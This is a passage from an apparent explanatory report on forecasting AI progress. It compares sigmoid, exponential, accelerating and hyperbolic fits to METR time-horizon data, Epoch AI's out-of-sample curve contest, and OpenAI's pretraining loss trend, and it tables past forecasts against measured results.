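Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies to the Wharton team's paper by pointing out that the next model released after the analysis was far above the paper's curve. The post compares the error to repeated official forecasts that growth in new solar installations was about to stop, and to United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would soon level off. It accepts that every exponential trend eventually flattens, but says that anyone who predicts when one will flatten should explain the cause.

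When there is no such explanation, the post recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one version of the rule, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *s*) of lasting another *s* years. For a trend seven years old, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The result depends heavily on when the trend is taken to have begun. Counting only the two years or so since reasoning models arrived would give about 50%.

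### Several futures from the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested the choice of curve more directly. It used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of METR's tasks and the ability of the models together, and tried four curves for the growth of ability over time. All four fitted about equally well. The next table shows the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years. Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with fully automated coding.

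| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The first three curves reach one-month tasks within a year of one another, but their dates for 125-year tasks are spread over more than two and a half years. The saturating curve almost never reaches either task length. This supports Ge and colleagues' more modest claim that the data alone cannot rule out a plateau, even though their own sigmoid put the plateau far too low.

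Horizons at 80% success are even less certain. According to the analysis, METR's figures were about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model had given 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's. The disagreement seems to come partly from how each analysis treats tasks without measured human times.

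### Is a doubling always the same size?

The trend can also mislead if each doubling of task length does not represent the same gain in ability. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount each time the time a human needs for it doubles. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve and fitted it to the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Their main model also let each task have its own difficulty and allowed related tasks to resemble one another.

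One analysis found that task difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human completion time, but elsewhere rises almost linearly with the logarithm of that time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The analysis's estimates predicted held-out results better than those of the standard method.

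Leading models passed through the flat region between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, and the reasoning models of 2025, so some of the apparent progress in those years may reflect the choice of tasks. The flat region cannot explain the growth since then, because o3 was already past it, with a horizon of an hour and a half. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. Their estimates do not use release dates, so their model does not assume the trend.

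Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects estimates of AI time horizons more than it affects their trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether it did.

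### A contest between eight curves

Good fits to past data had not settled the question, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared curves by how well they predicted results that were not used to fit them. It used four measures: Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

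| Form | Formula (t in years) | Pace of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | constant within each group |
| Line with an optional break | up to two joined segments | constant after the break |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c·ln t), c ≥ 0 | constant, or rising slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | constant, or rising |
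| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, p > 1 | rising |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct), c > 0 | rising |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 − t) | infinite when t reaches t0 |

Epoch AI fitted each form to the early data, predicted the later results, added one more observation and repeated the process. It ranked the forms mainly by their errors over the next six months. The reasoning split did best overall on three of the four measures. On those three measures, reasoning models started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

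Progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, and a single line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may therefore be slower in other areas, but on WeirdML it was steady and did not level off.

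None of the eight forms was S-shaped. A broken line could have shown a change to a slower pace, but no form could have shown growth approaching an upper limit. The contest is therefore good evidence that progress accelerated, but it did not test whether an S-shaped curve would have predicted the results better. Even if it had tested this, predictions over six months would reveal little about the height of a distant plateau.

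The acceleration may also have come from one-time speedups at different companies. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separates Epoch AI's index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The highest score overall came from OpenAI at first and Anthropic later, so progress can look as if it accelerated repeatedly even though each company sped up only once. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speedups, a curve that projects further acceleration would be too optimistic.

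### OpenAI's loss before and after February 2026

For years, OpenAI's pretraining losses, a separate measure of the trend, looked like a plateau. Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the losses by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The speed-up could be between fourfold and tenfold, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

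At the end of 2025, someone fitting a curve with a floor to most of OpenAI's models would probably have put the floor near a loss of 0.9. Later models had losses well below that. The new line cannot continue indefinitely, because a fall of 0.156 a year from a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in under five years.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, according to thezvi, who doubts it. The small test set and the change of tokeniser after GPT-4 could both have distorted the series. But the tokeniser changed long before 2026, so that change alone can't explain why loss fell so quickly that year.

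gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the break but offers a more ordinary explanation for it. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and in early 2026 it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. Several delayed improvements would then have arrived at once, followed by larger training runs. If this is right, the rapid fall is partly a return to an older trend and may slow once OpenAI has caught up.

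Anthropic's losses suggest a smaller change. Techkoll reports that they also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before then. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output, such as long reasoning. Progress in that skill could have raised scores while loss was nearly flat, which could explain why Epoch AI's index and METR's own capability index show no matching break.

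### Curves that reach infinity

The opposite of a false plateau is a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date. This happens if each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. If the first takes T months and each later one takes q times as long as its predecessor, the time for n doublings is

T·(1 − q^n)/(1 − q)

With T = 4 and q = 0.9, a one-hour horizon reaches 1,024 hours, about half a working year, after 26 months. It exceeds 500 working years after 35 months and 500,000 after 38 months. Any number of further doublings would fit into the next two months.

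The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, included a growth path of this kind, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The blogger titotal criticised the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), partly because the curve becomes infinite at a finite date whatever the starting point. In the example, starting from a horizon about a thousand times shorter delays the 1,024-hour mark only from month 26 to month 35. The forecast therefore depends largely on the assumed speed-up and very little on the current ability of AI.

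An AI can have an infinite time horizon without having infinite ability. Suppose its success rate falls from 90% on short tasks towards 60% on very long ones. Its 50% horizon is infinite because the rate never drops to 50%, yet it still fails on about two in five of the longest tasks. A person or organisation that can divide a long project into manageable parts may also have no finite horizon in this sense. So it is reasonable to consider curves on which the horizon becomes infinite, but anyone who uses one to predict when that will happen needs evidence for the date.

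METR's data don't show that AI progress is levelling off. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. Fitting the curve to the data hardly moved that date from the one initially assumed.

### Forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts of AI progress can now be checked against results. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% that month. They had not expected a score of about 52% until 2025.

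Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems, were too high. Commenters on tdko's Shortform noted that *AI 2027* had forecast 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) predicted models' general ratings from their release dates, then predicted their scores from those ratings. It forecast 87% for the start of 2026, but in February the record was 80.9%. Faulty tests probably explain part of this miss, since OpenAI's later audit found enough of them to limit an honest score to about 84%.

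One commenter read *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve as predicting a time horizon of about four hours at 80% success for the end of 2025. METR estimated 42 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time.

| Forecast | Predicted | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | about 75% | too high |
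| SWE-bench Verified, start of 2026 (Pimpale and colleagues) | 87% | 80.9% | too high |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 4 hours | 42 minutes | too high |
| 50% time horizon, November 2025 (doubling every seven months from o3) | 3 hours 10 minutes | 4 hours 50 minutes | too low |
| Ceiling on the 50% time horizon (single sigmoid) | about 3 hours 20 minutes | about 12 hours by February 2026 | too low |

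The two time-horizon forecasts for late 2025 missed in opposite directions. METR's was too low because its seven-month doubling time, based on models released since 2019, averaged the recent acceleration with years of slower growth. *AI 2027*'s curve assumed that growth would accelerate faster than it did. METR's forecast about month-long software tasks is not due until 2030, but the three curves that kept rising in the Bayesian reanalysis reach month-long tasks, on average, between November 2027 and September 2028.
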